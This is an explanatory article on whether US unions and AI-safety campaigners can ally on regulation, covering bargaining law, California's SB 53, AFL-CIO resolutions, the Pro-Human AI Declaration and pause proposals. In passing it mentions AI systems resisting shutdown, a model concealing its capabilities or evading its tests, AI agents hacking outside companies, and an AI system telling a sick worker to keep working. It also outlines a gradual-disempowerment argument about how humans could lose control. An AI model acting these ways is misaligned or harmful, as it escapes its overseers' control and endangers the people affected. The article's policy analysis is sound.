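# Labor unions and worker movements as allies on AI regulation

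## How unions act on AI policy and what catastrophic-risk rules require

A labor union is an organization of workers who deal with their employer as a group, mainly through collective bargaining, the negotiation of a binding contract on pay and working conditions. Unions have fought over new machinery since the nineteenth century and over artificial intelligence since the 2020s, mostly to protect jobs and working conditions. Meanwhile, a separate set of researchers and campaigners has pressed governments for limits on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, and on the companies that develop it. They fear that such systems could cause mass deaths or escape human control. These campaigners are few and unions have millions of members, so they have an obvious reason to seek an alliance. Whether it would work depends partly on what unions can do and what they have asked for so far.

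Most large American unions belong to a labor federation, which speaks for its member unions but does not control them. The biggest is the AFL-CIO, which had 65 member unions representing 15 million workers in June 2026, according to Fortune (2026). At its 2026 convention it gave its state and local bodies five core functions, which North Shore AFL-CIO's *A Summary of Resolutions Passed at the 30th AFL-CIO Convention* lists as political action, legislative advocacy, community engagement, organizing, and crisis response and strike solidarity. Bargaining is not on the list because the member unions negotiate their own contracts. They also form their own views on AI. AFSCME, the union of state and local government staff, complains in *Artificial Intelligence in the Workplace* (2026), a resolution for its August convention, that officials use AI tools as an excuse to cut jobs and services. The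 construction unions, known as the building trades, see AI mainly as a source of work.

The U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics, in its *Union Members Summary* (2026), counted 14.7 million union members in 2025, or 10.0 percent of wage and salary workers, down from 20.1 percent in 1983. The AFL-CIO's figure of 15 million is higher even though the official count also covers large unions outside the federation, such as the Teamsters. The federation presumably includes retirees and other people the survey leaves out. Union members make up 32.9 percent of workers in the public sector and 5.9 percent in the private sector. The rate is 13.6 percent in transportation and warehousing but only 0.8 percent in finance, 1.2 percent in insurance and 1.3 percent in professional and technical services, which includes scientific research and computer systems design. Unions are therefore weakest in the desk jobs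 that language models imitate best and in the kind of work that produces the models.

### Contracts, strikes, lobbying, lawsuits and elections

A contract is a union's most direct tool, but contracts on AI vary widely in how strictly they limit employers. The International Longshoremen's Association, a dockworkers' union, won a ban on fully automated equipment. The health care company Kaiser Permanente and an alliance of its unions agreed to a much weaker measure, a national AI task force of five labor and five management members. According to MIT Sloan (2026), the members will share information about planned AI systems, bring in experts and make recommendations.

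Unions back their contract demands with the threat of a strike. In the summer of 2023, Hollywood's screenwriters and actors were on strike at the same time. On the 46th day of the joint strikes, they were still deadlocked with the studios over the fear that AI-generated content would replace them, Bloomberg Law reported in *Unions Must Be at Forefront of AI Battle, AFL-CIO President Says*.

Unions can reach beyond a single employer by lobbying. In the spring of 2026, forty organizations urged Congress to center workers in federal AI legislation. The AFL-CIO's Technology Institute and the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank close to the unions, were two of the four groups that led the effort. The Economic Policy Institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026) records that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit known for its warnings about human extinction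 from AI, signed later. The letter is about how employers use AI, so the safety group was supporting labor on a labor issue.

Unions also take legal action, often before the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the federal agency that enforces labor law in most of the private sector. In May 2025 the actors' union SAG-AFTRA filed a charge there against Llama Productions, arguing that the company had to bargain before replacing human performers with AI.

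Finally, unions campaign in elections. In April 2026, AFL-CIO president Liz Shuler said organized labor would make AI guardrails a key issue in that year's midterms (Ryan 2026, *Labor To Make AI A Key Issue In Midterms, AFL-CIO Head Says*). By June, the federation's leaders were pressing possible 2028 presidential candidates.

Contracts and strikes put pressure on employers. They put little pressure on a company that trains frontier models but employs no union members, so unions can influence it mainly through legislators, voters and the courts.

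### What employers must bargain over

Even where a union represents the staff, American law limits what the union can force an employer to discuss. The National Labor Relations Act requires private employers to bargain in good faith over "wages, hours, and other terms and conditions of employment", which lawyers call mandatory subjects. An employer need not agree to the union's proposals, but it must bargain before changing a mandatory subject, and the union may strike over one. Other lawful topics are called permissive subjects. Either side can raise them, and they can agree to include them in a contract, but neither may insist on them to the point of deadlock.

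The leading case on the boundary is the U.S. Supreme Court's *First National Maintenance Corp. v. National Labor Relations Board* (1981). The employer supplied about 35 cleaners to a Brooklyn nursing home. Its weekly fee had fallen from $500 to $250, and it was losing money. In the summer of 1977 it gave up the contract and dismissed the cleaners, who had voted for a union only months before. The union asked for a delay so that it could bargain, but the company refused. The NLRB ordered the company to bargain over both the decision to leave and its consequences.

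The Court overturned that order by seven votes to two. Justice Blackmun, writing for the majority, sorted management decisions by how directly they involve the employment relationship. Advertising, product design and financing affect workers only indirectly. The order of layoffs, production quotas and work rules are almost entirely about that relationship. Dropping the nursing home fell between the two, because it ended jobs but depended on whether the contract was profitable. For decisions of this sort, the Court required an employer to bargain only if the benefit to labor relations and the bargaining process outweighs the burden on the business. The majority held that the burden is greater when a company shuts part of its operation for purely economic reasons.

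The cleaners' union still had a right to effects bargaining, which covers the consequences of a management decision for workers rather than the decision itself. The company accepted that duty and agreed on severance pay. The NLRB applied the same distinction in 2026 to Forepeak Steel, which had closed entirely. It found that the firm had every right to close but broke the law by failing to bargain over the effects on its workers (Bloomberg Law, 2026). Effects bargaining can get people money, notice or a transfer, but it usually starts after the employer has made the decision, when the union has little bargaining power left.

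Whether employers must bargain with unions over adopting AI is unsettled. The Supreme Court expressly left "automation" for later cases in a footnote to *First National Maintenance*. Its 1964 *Fibreboard* decision favors the unions. It required a manufacturer to bargain over handing maintenance work to a contractor, because the same work continued in the same plant and the aim was to save on labor. An insurer that replaces its claims clerks with software to cut wages looks a lot like that manufacturer. If the insurer instead adopts AI to sell a new kind of policy, it has a decent argument under *First National Maintenance* that it need not bargain. Many real decisions will have both motives, and as of early 2026 the NLRB had not ruled on a layoff caused by AI.

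Some unions have withdrawn novel cases because they fear that President Trump's appointees to the labor board would set a precedent against them. That fear looks reasonable. In February 2026 the board's Republican majority declined to require compensation for workers whose employers unlawfully refuse to bargain while contesting a union's election victory, according to Bloomberg Law's *Labor Board Declines Strengthening Refusal-to-Bargain Remedies* (2026). In August the Senate confirmed a third Republican member, and Law360's *Confirmations To Labor Board Set Up Policy Shift* predicted that the board would begin to rethink many union-friendly precedents.

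In *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI*, published by the Economic Policy Institute in November 2026, Margaret Poydock and Samantha Sanders ask Congress to pass bills such as the PRO Act. They argue that workers are best placed to see how AI affects their jobs, and that unions have already won limits on surveillance and protections against losing jobs or tasks to machines. The AFL-CIO's Technology Institute is a partner in the series, so the paper is advocacy, but its examples of contract wins are real. The PRO Act would mostly help unions form in more workplaces. According to the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, it would stiffen penalties for union busting and protect workers who organize. Neither change would by itself expand what employers must bargain over. For state and local government staff, whose bargaining rights depend on state law,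 the Center goes further and proposes that states make AI a mandatory subject of bargaining.

None of this gives unions much influence over how frontier models are built. The Court listed product design among the decisions that have only an "indirect and attenuated impact" on employment. If engineers at an AI company formed a union, their employer would have to bargain over their hours but could probably refuse to bargain over whether to train or release a particular model.

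### Three kinds of AI rule

Laws can of course do what bargaining cannot, but "AI regulation" covers rules with quite different targets.

Workplace AI rules govern how employers use AI on workers or in place of them. A typical example is the No Robot Bosses Act, a bill in Congress that would stop employers from relying on software alone for decisions such as hiring, discipline and firing. The duty falls on the employer when it puts a system to use, regardless of who built the system or how powerful it is.

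A human-in-the-loop mandate is a law or contract clause that requires a person to operate, supervise or approve what an automated system does. This kind of rule also applies at the point of use. It directly preserves a job, and supporters usually defend it on public safety grounds too. In 2023 California's legislature passed AB 316, which would have required a trained human operator aboard heavy self-driving trucks on public roads, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

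Catastrophic-risk measures target developers and apply earlier. They include safety testing, incident reporting, liability for mass harm and, at the strictest, a pause in development, which would apply before training even starts. California's SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, is a modest example. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, a threshold that only the largest projects reach. The biggest of these companies must publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage, from a single incident. They must also report on their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents.

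A company could comply fully with SB 53 and still sell its model to an employer who uses it to dismiss half the staff. A hospital could follow every workplace AI rule while running a model whose developer never checked whether it can help someone make a pathogen. Support for catastrophic-risk rules is therefore weak evidence of support for workplace rules, and vice versa, so a union that says it wants "AI safety" could mean either kind.

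### Where the AFL-CIO stands

The federation launched what it calls its Workers First Initiative on AI in October 2025. The founding document, the AFL-CIO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), sets out eight priorities:

- stronger labor rights and collective bargaining
- guardrails against harmful uses of AI at work
- copyright and intellectual property protection
- training
- a voice for workers in AI research and development
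- transparency and accountability
- standards for government purchasing
- civil rights and democratic integrity

Nearly all the detail concerns workplaces. The authors want employers to tell workers what data they collect, humans to review automated decisions, and workers to have a right to appeal decisions about scheduling, pay, discipline and firing. Much of this concerns algorithmic management, the use of software to assign, monitor, rate or discipline workers.

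A few of the AFL-CIO's demands resemble catastrophic-risk measures. The federation wants testing before and during use to reduce dangers to "workers and the public", whistleblower protection for workers who report harms from AI, and legal liability with large financial penalties. SB 53 also protects whistleblowers, specifically employees of frontier developers who report catastrophic dangers. But the harms the AFL-CIO describes are injury, discrimination, surveillance, job loss, and deepfakes in elections, and it does not mention catastrophic risk.

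Lorena Gonzalez, who leads California's state labor federation and helped launch the initiative, went further in the AFL-CIO's press release, calling unregulated AI an "existential threat to workers, the public and humanity." It's hard to know how literally to take this. The same release uses "AI safety" for the whole worker-centered program, and the principles contain no corresponding demand on frontier developers.

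The AFL-CIO's convention in Minneapolis in June 2026 was the obvious occasion to go further. Axios reported in *Unions prepare for battle over AI in 2028 elections* that delegates easily passed a resolution on AI after speeches against surveillance pricing, "bossware" and digital replicas (computer-generated copies of a real performer's voice or likeness). The AI passage is part of *Resolution 7* (2026), "We want good jobs today and tomorrow", a long text that also covers trade, shipbuilding and electricity. The passage repeats the eight principles and adds three objectives: guardrails for the safety and wellbeing of working families, guarantees for people going through economic transitions, and growth and opportunity for future generations.

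The resolution that the federation's Executive Council put to the delegates does not mention catastrophic risk, extinction, loss of control or frontier models. The closest it comes is a warning that unregulated AI is a "clear and present danger to our safety, our privacy" and democracy. The council also accuses "Big Tech billionaires" of unleashing untested and potentially dangerous technologies, and wants working people to decide "how and whether" companies develop and deploy AI. "Whether" could be read generously to allow for a pause, but the concrete demand is narrower. It is that employers bargain over the development and deployment of AI in the workplace, which still goes well beyond what *First National Maintenance* guarantees. The federation also insists in the resolution that union labor build and run the country's data centers, and several leaders at the convention rejected a moratorium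 on building them.

The largest American labor federation campaigns for AI regulation but has not specifically asked for catastrophic-risk measures. People disagree about what this means for alliances. Some hold that job loss and loss of control come from the same companies and the same AI race, so one campaign should fight both. The Pro-Human AI Declaration is based on this view. Others reply that the two concerns need different laws, and that a joint campaign will focus on workplace rules that do nothing to prevent a catastrophe. Still others think unions have good reason to want the industry to grow, because it brings construction work and returns on their pension funds. Mills Rodrigo (2026), in *Why Isn't American Labor Leading the Fight Against AI?*, finds that many unions see reasons to back the industry.

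## The view that job loss and loss of control call for a common campaign

People who want a single campaign usually start with the companies. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and a few rivals hope to build systems that can do most paid work, and those systems would also take over many decisions that people now make. Hardin (2026), in *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition*, quotes Anthony Aguirre, president of the Future of Life Institute, who uses one phrase for both job loss and loss of control, Silicon Valley's "reckless race-to-replace humans". Senator Bernie Sanders, a longtime ally of the unions, makes the same connection in *AI poses unprecedented threats. Congress must act now*. He cites his staff's finding that AI and robots could replace nearly 100 million American jobs within ten years, and later asks whether people will "lose their ability to control the planet".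 A writer for Common Dreams, a progressive news site, argues that the race to build systems more capable than people could create risks "that make every other victory impossible to sustain".

Job loss and loss of control partly share a source. A company that tries to automate its own researchers is removing people from both jobs and control. But self-driving trucks and older customer service software can eliminate jobs without anyone training a frontier model, and the employer who dismisses the workers is usually not the company that develops the AI.

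The case for an alliance also rests on shared remedies. In *We Must Keep Humans in Control*, Randi Weingarten (2026), president of the American Federation of Teachers (AFT), argues that safeguards on frontier AI must be "binding and independently verified". She notes that her union already demands such commitments from AI companies that want to sell to schools. Liability could work similarly, since a developer that has to pay for the harm its products do has a reason to check a hiring tool for bias and a frontier model for help with bioweapons. The two causes overlap even more on a pause, which would delay both the models that could replace the next group of workers and those that might escape control, though employers could keep installing existing ones.

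This overlap is mostly in the form of the rules. Checking whether a classroom product protects pupils' data takes different skills and tests from checking whether a model conceals what it can do. Still, a legislature that has accepted outside audits for one kind of AI product may find it easier to require them for another.

Unions would also bring things that safety groups lack, above all members. The AFT (2026) counts 1.875 million members, whereas the Future of Life Institute has about 35 staff. Union money is a weaker reason for an alliance, since the institute was able to budget up to $8 million for an advertising campaign in five states. Unions also endorse candidates, and Nguyen (2026) notes in *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* that American tax law bars the institute from doing so because it is a charity.

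Weingarten told Nguyen that her union might have pushed the issue of child safety on its own, but it could put only so much pressure on lawmakers. If it joined with other unions, religious groups and some conservatives, she said, lawmakers would start to worry. If the government won't act, Weingarten said, "the people have to force the government to do it".

AFL-CIO president Liz Shuler told Semafor reporter Mueller that the federation uses its local labor councils to send members to their state legislatures because little is happening in Washington. That could be useful to safety campaigners, since state legislatures also pass bills like SB 53. The federation's own poll found that workers trust unions more than anyone else to protect them from AI's negative effects, but that trust is presumably about jobs, and union leaders have no special authority on pathogens.

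### Whether people keep power if nobody needs their work

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas, Nora Ammann and colleagues (2025) offer a deeper reason than tactics to connect job loss and loss of control. They argue that people could lose control of their future without any AI system rebelling. Economies and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions can't run without them. A government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and a company needs staff. As AI takes over these roles, governments and companies have less reason to keep people content. Losses in one area also make it harder to resist losses in another. For example, companies that no longer need workers can spend their profits on lobbying for laws that suit them. Kulveit and colleagues think humanity could end up permanently unable to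 control its future.

One of the paper's authors, writing for Imagining the Digital Future, thinks that people could lose all power and go extinct, either quickly through a rogue AI or gradually in this way, and that this outcome could be more likely than not.

The argument needs roughly four premises:

1. Institutions have looked after ordinary people partly because they needed their work, taxes and military service.
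2. AI will become able to supply nearly all of this more cheaply.
3. Competition will push companies and governments to use it, including those that would rather keep people.
4. Votes, property rights and courts will not protect people for long once nobody depends on them.

The main objection to the claim about votes and courts is that people could perhaps lose their jobs and still keep their power, provided that elections and property law survive. Pensioners do no paid work, yet democracies spend heavily on them because they vote. Norway is still a democracy, even though its government gets much of its money from oil and so depends less on taxing wages. AI systems that faithfully serve their users might even help people defend elections and property law.

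These examples are weaker than they look. Pensioners live in countries that still need younger people to work, and Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil. Saudi Arabia was not, and it has used its oil money to provide for its citizens while giving them little say in government. All these countries still need a lot of human labor, so none of them comes close to testing the claim. It seems plausible that full displacement of workers would weaken a check on the powerful, but no one knows how much protection would remain.

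Even if the argument is right, it covers only one route to catastrophe. A model could help a terrorist make a pathogen without putting anyone out of work.

The argument also does not fit well with what many labor leaders want. Sanders told Fuller, in *Can America's Working Class Organize Before AI Crushes It?*, that the struggle is over who benefits from AI. He saw nothing wrong with robots letting people work 20 hours a week instead of 40 with no loss of pay. On Kulveit and colleagues' account, people who lived comfortably but did no necessary work would still be in danger, because they would have nothing to withhold. Severance pay and retraining would do little about this. A human-in-the-loop mandate might help, because it keeps people necessary, but society would have to keep paying people for work that machines could do better.

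A strike works only while the employer needs the strikers, so unions will have more power before AI has displaced many workers than afterwards. For anyone who accepts this view's premises, that is probably the best reason to build the alliance now.

### What unions endorsed in the Pro-Human AI Declaration

The alliance has produced one major joint text so far, the Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which sets out 33 principles. It came out of a meeting in New Orleans in late January 2026, where Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the institute, brought together about 90 people, including church leaders, conservative academics and union representatives. The organizers deliberately invited nobody from the AI industry. They published the declaration on March 4. According to Nguyen, even its least popular position had the support of 94 percent of those at the meeting.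 Weingarten could not attend but helped draft it.

Several of the principles are strict catastrophic-risk measures, none of which SB 53 requires. The Declaration would prohibit the development of superintelligence, AI that surpasses human intelligence, unless scientists broadly agree that it can be done "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. Powerful systems would need an off-switch that lets their operators shut them down promptly. Developers would be barred from designing systems that can copy themselves, improve themselves autonomously, resist shutdown or control weapons of mass destruction. Highly autonomous systems would need an independent review before development starts if it isn't obvious that people can control them.

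Labor's own agenda is almost absent from the document. The preamble warns that machines will replace people "in most jobs", but none of the 33 principles mentions unions, collective bargaining, layoffs or surveillance at work. The closest are calls to share AI's economic benefits broadly and to require democratic support for decisions about its role in transforming work. The unions that signed therefore supported a program much closer to the safety movement's than to their own. Their signatures are real evidence that some unions are willing to cooperate, although signing a list of principles requires little of them.

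The AFT, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the AFL-CIO's Technology Institute signed, but the AFL-CIO itself did not. Nguyen at first listed the AFL-CIO as a signatory, based on information from the Future of Life Institute, and later corrected the article, explaining that the Technology Institute is a separate entity. Neither the AFL-CIO nor the Technology Institute can commit the member unions to a position, so the electricians, for example, can still oppose a ban on superintelligence.

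The Technology Institute was also careful about what it endorsed. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* asks signatories to agree only with "the spirit" of its principles. In a supplemental statement below it, the Technology Institute supports that spirit and affirms the five headings that group the principles, such as "Keeping Humans in Charge", but does not repeat the clauses on superintelligence or shutdown. It adds three points that the Declaration left out: work is essential to human dignity, nobody should treat the adoption of AI as inevitable, and governments should follow the AFL-CIO's eight priorities. The statement could be read as a polite endorsement with the federation's usual program attached. The AFL-CIO's convention three months later also said nothing about superintelligence, which fits that reading.

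By early December, 908 individuals and 313 organizations had signed. The supporters Hardin named at the launch did not include the Teamsters, the United Auto Workers, the Service Employees International Union or any construction union, whose members build data centers. That list was partial, and some of these unions may have signed since. The unions it did name represent teachers and performers, who have their own reasons to worry about chatbots and digital replicas.

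The coalition's breadth also has drawbacks. On September 15, 2026, the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington brought Sanders together with Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, to press Congress to act faster on AI, according to *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage to promote curbs on AI* (Javaid, 2026). Senator Elizabeth Warren backed a pause on advanced AI the next day, according to *Hit the brakes* (Stan, 2026). Weingarten and Shuler also spoke at the Assembly, according to the World Socialist Web Site's *AFT President Weingarten's AI "safety standard" is a corporatist pact with Microsoft* (2026). The site, which is hostile to both union leaders and to mainstream unions generally, calls Bannon a fascist and the event a "red-brown alliance". Few union members share its politics, but many on the left will dislike seeing their leaders beside Bannon, and a safety campaign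 that needs Republican votes can't easily do without people like him.

### Weingarten's call for a pause

Weingarten seems to have moved further toward the safety movement in 2026 than any other union leader. In an older column for the AFT, she mentioned experts' warnings of human extinction, but only as one worry among several. In the spring of 2026, she was still reassuring readers in *The Race Around AI*: "I'm not calling for a ban on AI or a bonfire of the Chromebooks." She wanted guardrails and federal regulation.

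By September 20 the AFT president's tone had changed. The AFT column *AI safety must be the priority* (2026) urged officials to make safety as important as innovation. VitalLaw's *AFT president says 'AI safety must be the priority'* quotes her as writing that warnings of rogue AI agents that might "dominate and even extinguish humanity" are no longer science fiction. Her claim is plainly about extinction, whereas it was much less clear what Lorena Gonzalez, the California labor leader, meant when she called AI an existential threat to humanity.

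On December 1 Weingarten called for an immediate pause on developing and deploying frontier systems "that pose potentially catastrophic or existential risks" until "meaningful, enforceable and independently verified ..." exist. She also wants to ban recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems independently modify and improve their own capabilities, because it could accelerate beyond human control. She says she is not calling for AI to be abandoned, and distinguishes using it to help a teacher or a nurse from building autonomous systems that escape human oversight.

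Her proposal goes well beyond SB 53 and anything in the AFL-CIO's program. It also leaves open who would decide which systems are dangerous enough to pause and how much automation of AI research would count as self-improvement, both of which a law would have to specify. Developers already use AI for a good deal of that research, so a ban on self-improvement could range from a minor restriction to a halt in much of their current work.

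Weingarten's case for the pause rests mostly on loss of control and on companies deciding for everyone how much risk to accept, though she also mentions workers' economic security. She later warns that an AI investment bubble is an "existential threat" to her members' retirement security. "Existential" can therefore refer to the end of humanity or to years of poor pension fund returns. Union members may well care about both, but anyone counting labor's statements about "existential" AI risk needs to check which one the speaker means.

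The pause appears to be Weingarten's own position, not adopted union policy. She writes "I am calling" for it, but uses "we" and "our union" when describing the AFT's existing work. In the union's most recent convention policy, *Preparing for the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, dated July 18, 2026, delegates demanded a "tech tax" on AI-driven profits, an enforceable right to bargain over whether employers buy and adopt AI, and a ban on companion chatbots for children under 16. They also opposed the unrestricted use of AI in warfare and wanted democratic oversight of how companies develop the technology. They did not ask for a pause, or for limits on superintelligence or self-improving systems. The AFT does not seem to have voted on either of Weingarten's demands since then.

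Her call is consistent with the resolution, which asks for strong regulation at every level of government, but it would be wrong to describe 1.875 million members as supporters of a pause. Her call still matters because the president of a large union can get meetings with senators, and because she made it even though, as the World Socialist Web Site points out, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic fund the union's AI training academy. The next convention vote would be a better test of whether the members agree.

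### Support for workers from the safety side

Safety groups have helped unions too. The Future of Life Institute signed the labor-led letter to Congress, as did Encode AI and Americans for Responsible Innovation, two groups with similar concerns. Unlike the Future of Life Institute, those two were apparently on the Economic Policy Institute's published list of signers from the start. Encode had earlier co-sponsored California's safety bill SB 1047. The letter's signers also include the AFT, AFSCME, the Communications Workers of America, the Service Employees and the Writers Guild of America West.

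The letter opens with the risks to workers from employers' use of AI, such as discrimination and lost privacy, but much of it is about who gets to regulate, on which both movements agree. The signatories attack President Trump's attempts to stop states from regulating AI, and want any federal law to be "a floor, not a ceiling". Federal pre-emption, the overriding of state laws by national law, could wipe out both a state's limits on automated firing and its safety rules for frontier developers. The two movements can oppose it without adopting each other's programs, which looks like a stronger basis for cooperation than a shared dislike of billionaires.

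Sanders links the two causes more visibly than any other politician, though he does so more clearly in his writing and bills than in his work with unions. In March 2026 he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to stop companies from building AI data centers until Congress passes an AI safety law. That law would have to prevent AI companies from releasing products that threaten, among other things, the "well-being of working families" and "the future of humanity".

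On April 16 Sanders promoted a data center moratorium at the Capitol beside Shuler, Weingarten and United Auto Workers president Shawn Fain. Leaders of the largest teachers' union, the flight attendants and the nurses also spoke, according to the AFT. The message was about jobs and who makes the decisions. The Miami Herald's *Sanders and Fain warn that AI, like NAFTA, could kill American jobs* describes Fain standing at a lectern reading "AI MUST BENEFIT WORKERS" and comparing AI to NAFTA, the 1990s trade agreement that his union blames for destroying factory towns. Weingarten asked why unions should have to fight over AI "contract by contract" when the problem is national. Axios's *Unions bash AI as opposition grows* reports that she also said humans must be in charge of society, "not a robot and not a chatbot". In context, this sounds more like a complaint about tech companies and the Trump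 administration than a demand for human control of AI in the safety movement's sense, though it could be either. None of these accounts mentions extinction.

In September Sanders turned to loss of control. He and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and to pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has rules in place. Individuals who broke the ban could face up to 20 years in prison. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* argues for the bill by citing recent cases of AI agents hacking into outside companies and the danger of new bioweapons. It does not mention job loss, and it lists no union among the bill's supporters. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) described Sanders as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright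 ban. Twelve days later he appeared at the Pro-Human Assembly. If Shuler was on the platform with him, that was a friendly gesture, but it did not commit the AFL-CIO to his bill.

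## The view that the two concerns need different laws and pull apart

Critics of the alliance expect the two causes to keep separating because they need different laws. The causes had already separated between Sanders's April event with union leaders and his September bill. Some critics are safety strategists who expect job loss to dominate any joint campaign. Others are labor writers and officials who complain that talk of extinction already draws attention away from workers.

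### Where in an AI system's life a rule applies

A frontier model passes through roughly four stages. Its developer trains it, then tests it and uses it in-house, then sells access to it, and finally an employer puts it to work. Most job loss happens at the last stage, so a rule about layoffs or automated firing doesn't apply until an employer uses the model.

Several of the dangers that safety campaigners fear most can arise before a model is sold. Thieves could steal it, or its developer could set it to work on improving its successor and lose track of what both systems were doing. Suppose a company trained a model that outperformed its own researchers and kept it in-house. Nobody outside the company would lose a job to it, and no other employer would owe anyone notice or a human review. Yet people who worry about loss of control would consider this one of the most dangerous situations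 possible.

Anton Leicht, a fellow at Carnegie who writes a newsletter on AI politics, warns in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (2025) that a popular movement could see it as a win if developers stopped releasing their advanced models and used them only internally, even though that could be counterproductive. Job rules might even push developers that way. If a law made it less profitable to sell AI as a replacement for clerks, a developer would give up less profit by using its computing power for its own research instead.

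One reply is that AI developers are employers too. A human-in-the-loop mandate covering their research would require a person to approve what AI systems do there, which is close to the limit on self-improvement that Weingarten wants. But unions have usually sought mandates for trucks, hiring and firing, so AI research would need a mandate written for it.

A more promising reply is that a rule that applies at the last stage can reduce what developers have to spend at the first. The writer Cory Doctorow, whom Willison (2025) quotes, says AI companies promise investors that AI will replace workers, and that employers will keep half of each lost worker's salary and pay the other half to the AI company. Mateescu, Nguyen and Pinto (2026), in *Last Place in the AI-First Economy*, likewise argue that the industry's promise depends on automating jobs. If they are right, limits on automation would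 reduce AI companies' revenue. An office that replaces four clerks who each cost $100,000 a year saves $400,000, of which the AI company gets $200,000 on Doctorow's split. If the law forces the office to keep one clerk to check the output, the saving falls to $300,000 and the AI company gets $150,000. Investors who expected a quarter less revenue across the economy would presumably pay for less computing.

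The effect on training would probably be smaller than that. Developers also sell to individuals, governments and foreign employers, whom an American mandate might not reach, and a company short of money might cut safety research before it cut computing. The reply also depends on job rules reducing what employers save. The Hollywood contracts and the laws on self-driving trucks are where to look for evidence that they do.

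### What five measures would do

The difference between the two kinds of rule is easier to see with specific measures. These estimates follow from how each one would work.

| Measure | Effect on displacement | Effect on catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Layoff notice | Small: delays each layoff by weeks or months | Almost none |
| Tax on automation | Moderate at first, if employers pay it for each job they replace | Small and indirect, through lower demand for AI |
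| Human sign-off | Small to large, depending on how much one person may approve | Small, unless it covers AI developers' own research |
| Safety testing before release | Small: delays new models | Moderate for misuse by customers, small for dangers inside the lab |
| Pause on training | Moderate: delays losses from new models only | Large while it lasts, if governments can enforce it |

Federal law already requires 60 days' notice of many large layoffs. Notice gives workers time to look for another job and gives a union time to bargain over severance, but the employer can still go ahead with the layoff, and the AI developer may never hear of it. If employers had to state whether AI was the reason, officials would at least learn how fast AI was taking over work.

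A tax on automation can prevent some layoffs. Say a clerk costs $60,000 a year and software that does the same work costs $40,000. A yearly tax of $25,000 on each job replaced makes the clerk the cheaper option. Once the software costs $10,000, replacing the clerk saves money even after the tax, so the tax would have to rise as AI got cheaper. The AFT's proposed "tech tax" would fall on AI-driven profits instead. It would deter fewer layoffs, because if automating is more profitable before a tax on profits, it usually still is afterwards. The money could support displaced workers, but the government would then depend on AI companies' profits for part of its revenue.

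The effect of human sign-off depends heavily on the workload. If an insurer has each clerk approve 20 claims a day, many clerks keep their jobs and have time to catch mistakes. If each clerk has to approve 2,000, most lose their jobs and the rest approve claims without really checking them. Unions and AI safety advocates therefore both want reviewers to have enough time. That could prevent a disaster in a power station or a weapons system, but it would do nothing about a model that someone stole from a lab.

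Safety testing before release has nearly the opposite strengths and weaknesses. A model that refuses to help with pathogens can still do a bookkeeper's work, and passing the test might speed up layoffs by reassuring employers that the product is reliable. Testing could keep a dangerous model away from the public if a failed test blocks the release, but by then the model has already been trained. Testing before internal use would cover more of the danger, but it wouldn't obviously help a bookkeeper.

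Of the five, only a pause on training would do much about both problems. Katja Grace (2026), in *AI unemployment and AI extinction are often the same*, calls the two "basically the same issue" and expects them to happen together in likely scenarios. She may well be right, but a shared cause leads to a shared remedy only if the law acts on that cause, and requiring notice of layoffs does not.

A pause also seems to be the measure labor leaders are least ready to support. Shuler rejects even a moratorium on new data centers, a milder step that would let companies keep training models in existing ones. In June she said AI needs guardrails but a moratorium isn't "the way to get there", according to The Real News Network. Weingarten now wants a pause on dangerous frontier systems, but over the summer she said her union did not support a national moratorium on data center construction, Mills Rodrigo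 reports. Her two positions are compatible, though a long pause on training would surely reduce demand for new data centers.

Some laws could serve both causes if legislators drafted them broadly. A whistleblower law could protect a nurse who reports a faulty diagnostic system as well as an engineer who reports that a model is evading its tests. Ordinary union contracts might also help. One commenter in *Could unions be an underrated driver for AI safety policy?*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that job security would make AI companies' staff more likely to voice safety concerns. Another expects a union of such staff to want their employer to "aggressively commercialize", much as fossil fuel unions defend fossil fuels. The best guide to which of them is right is how AI companies' staff have used their influence so far.

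Incident reporting is hard to share between the two concerns. In April, Shuler described a sick worker who died after an AI system told them to keep working or risk being fired, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AFL-CIO President Calls AI 'Single Biggest Threat to Working People'*. A union wants such an incident on a public register, but it falls far below SB 53's threshold for a catastrophe, and the software was probably not a frontier model. One agency could collect both kinds of report, but it would need separate definitions and different experts to read each kind.

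### Whether money can settle labor's demands

A union campaign could achieve its goals without placing any limits on frontier AI. People's World's *AFL-CIO’s Shuler* reports that if AI displaces workers, the AFL-CIO wants them to have advance notice, income support, help with finding new work, and "effective training and retraining". A government could grant all of this without regulating how AI models are trained. Shuler told the National Press Club that workers are not anti-technology. "What we are is anti-greed," she said, as quoted in the National Press Club's *AFL-CIO's Shuler says AI will be labor's next big battleground*. Giving workers a fair share of the profits would be a reasonable response to greed, but it would not make anyone better able to control the technology.

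OpenAI and Anthropic have published proposals for shorter working weeks, public wealth funds and a new tax system, according to *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*. For safety campaigners, some of these proposals could be worse than nothing. A public fund that held shares in AI companies would pay out more as the companies grew, so everyone who received money from it would have a reason to oppose a pause.

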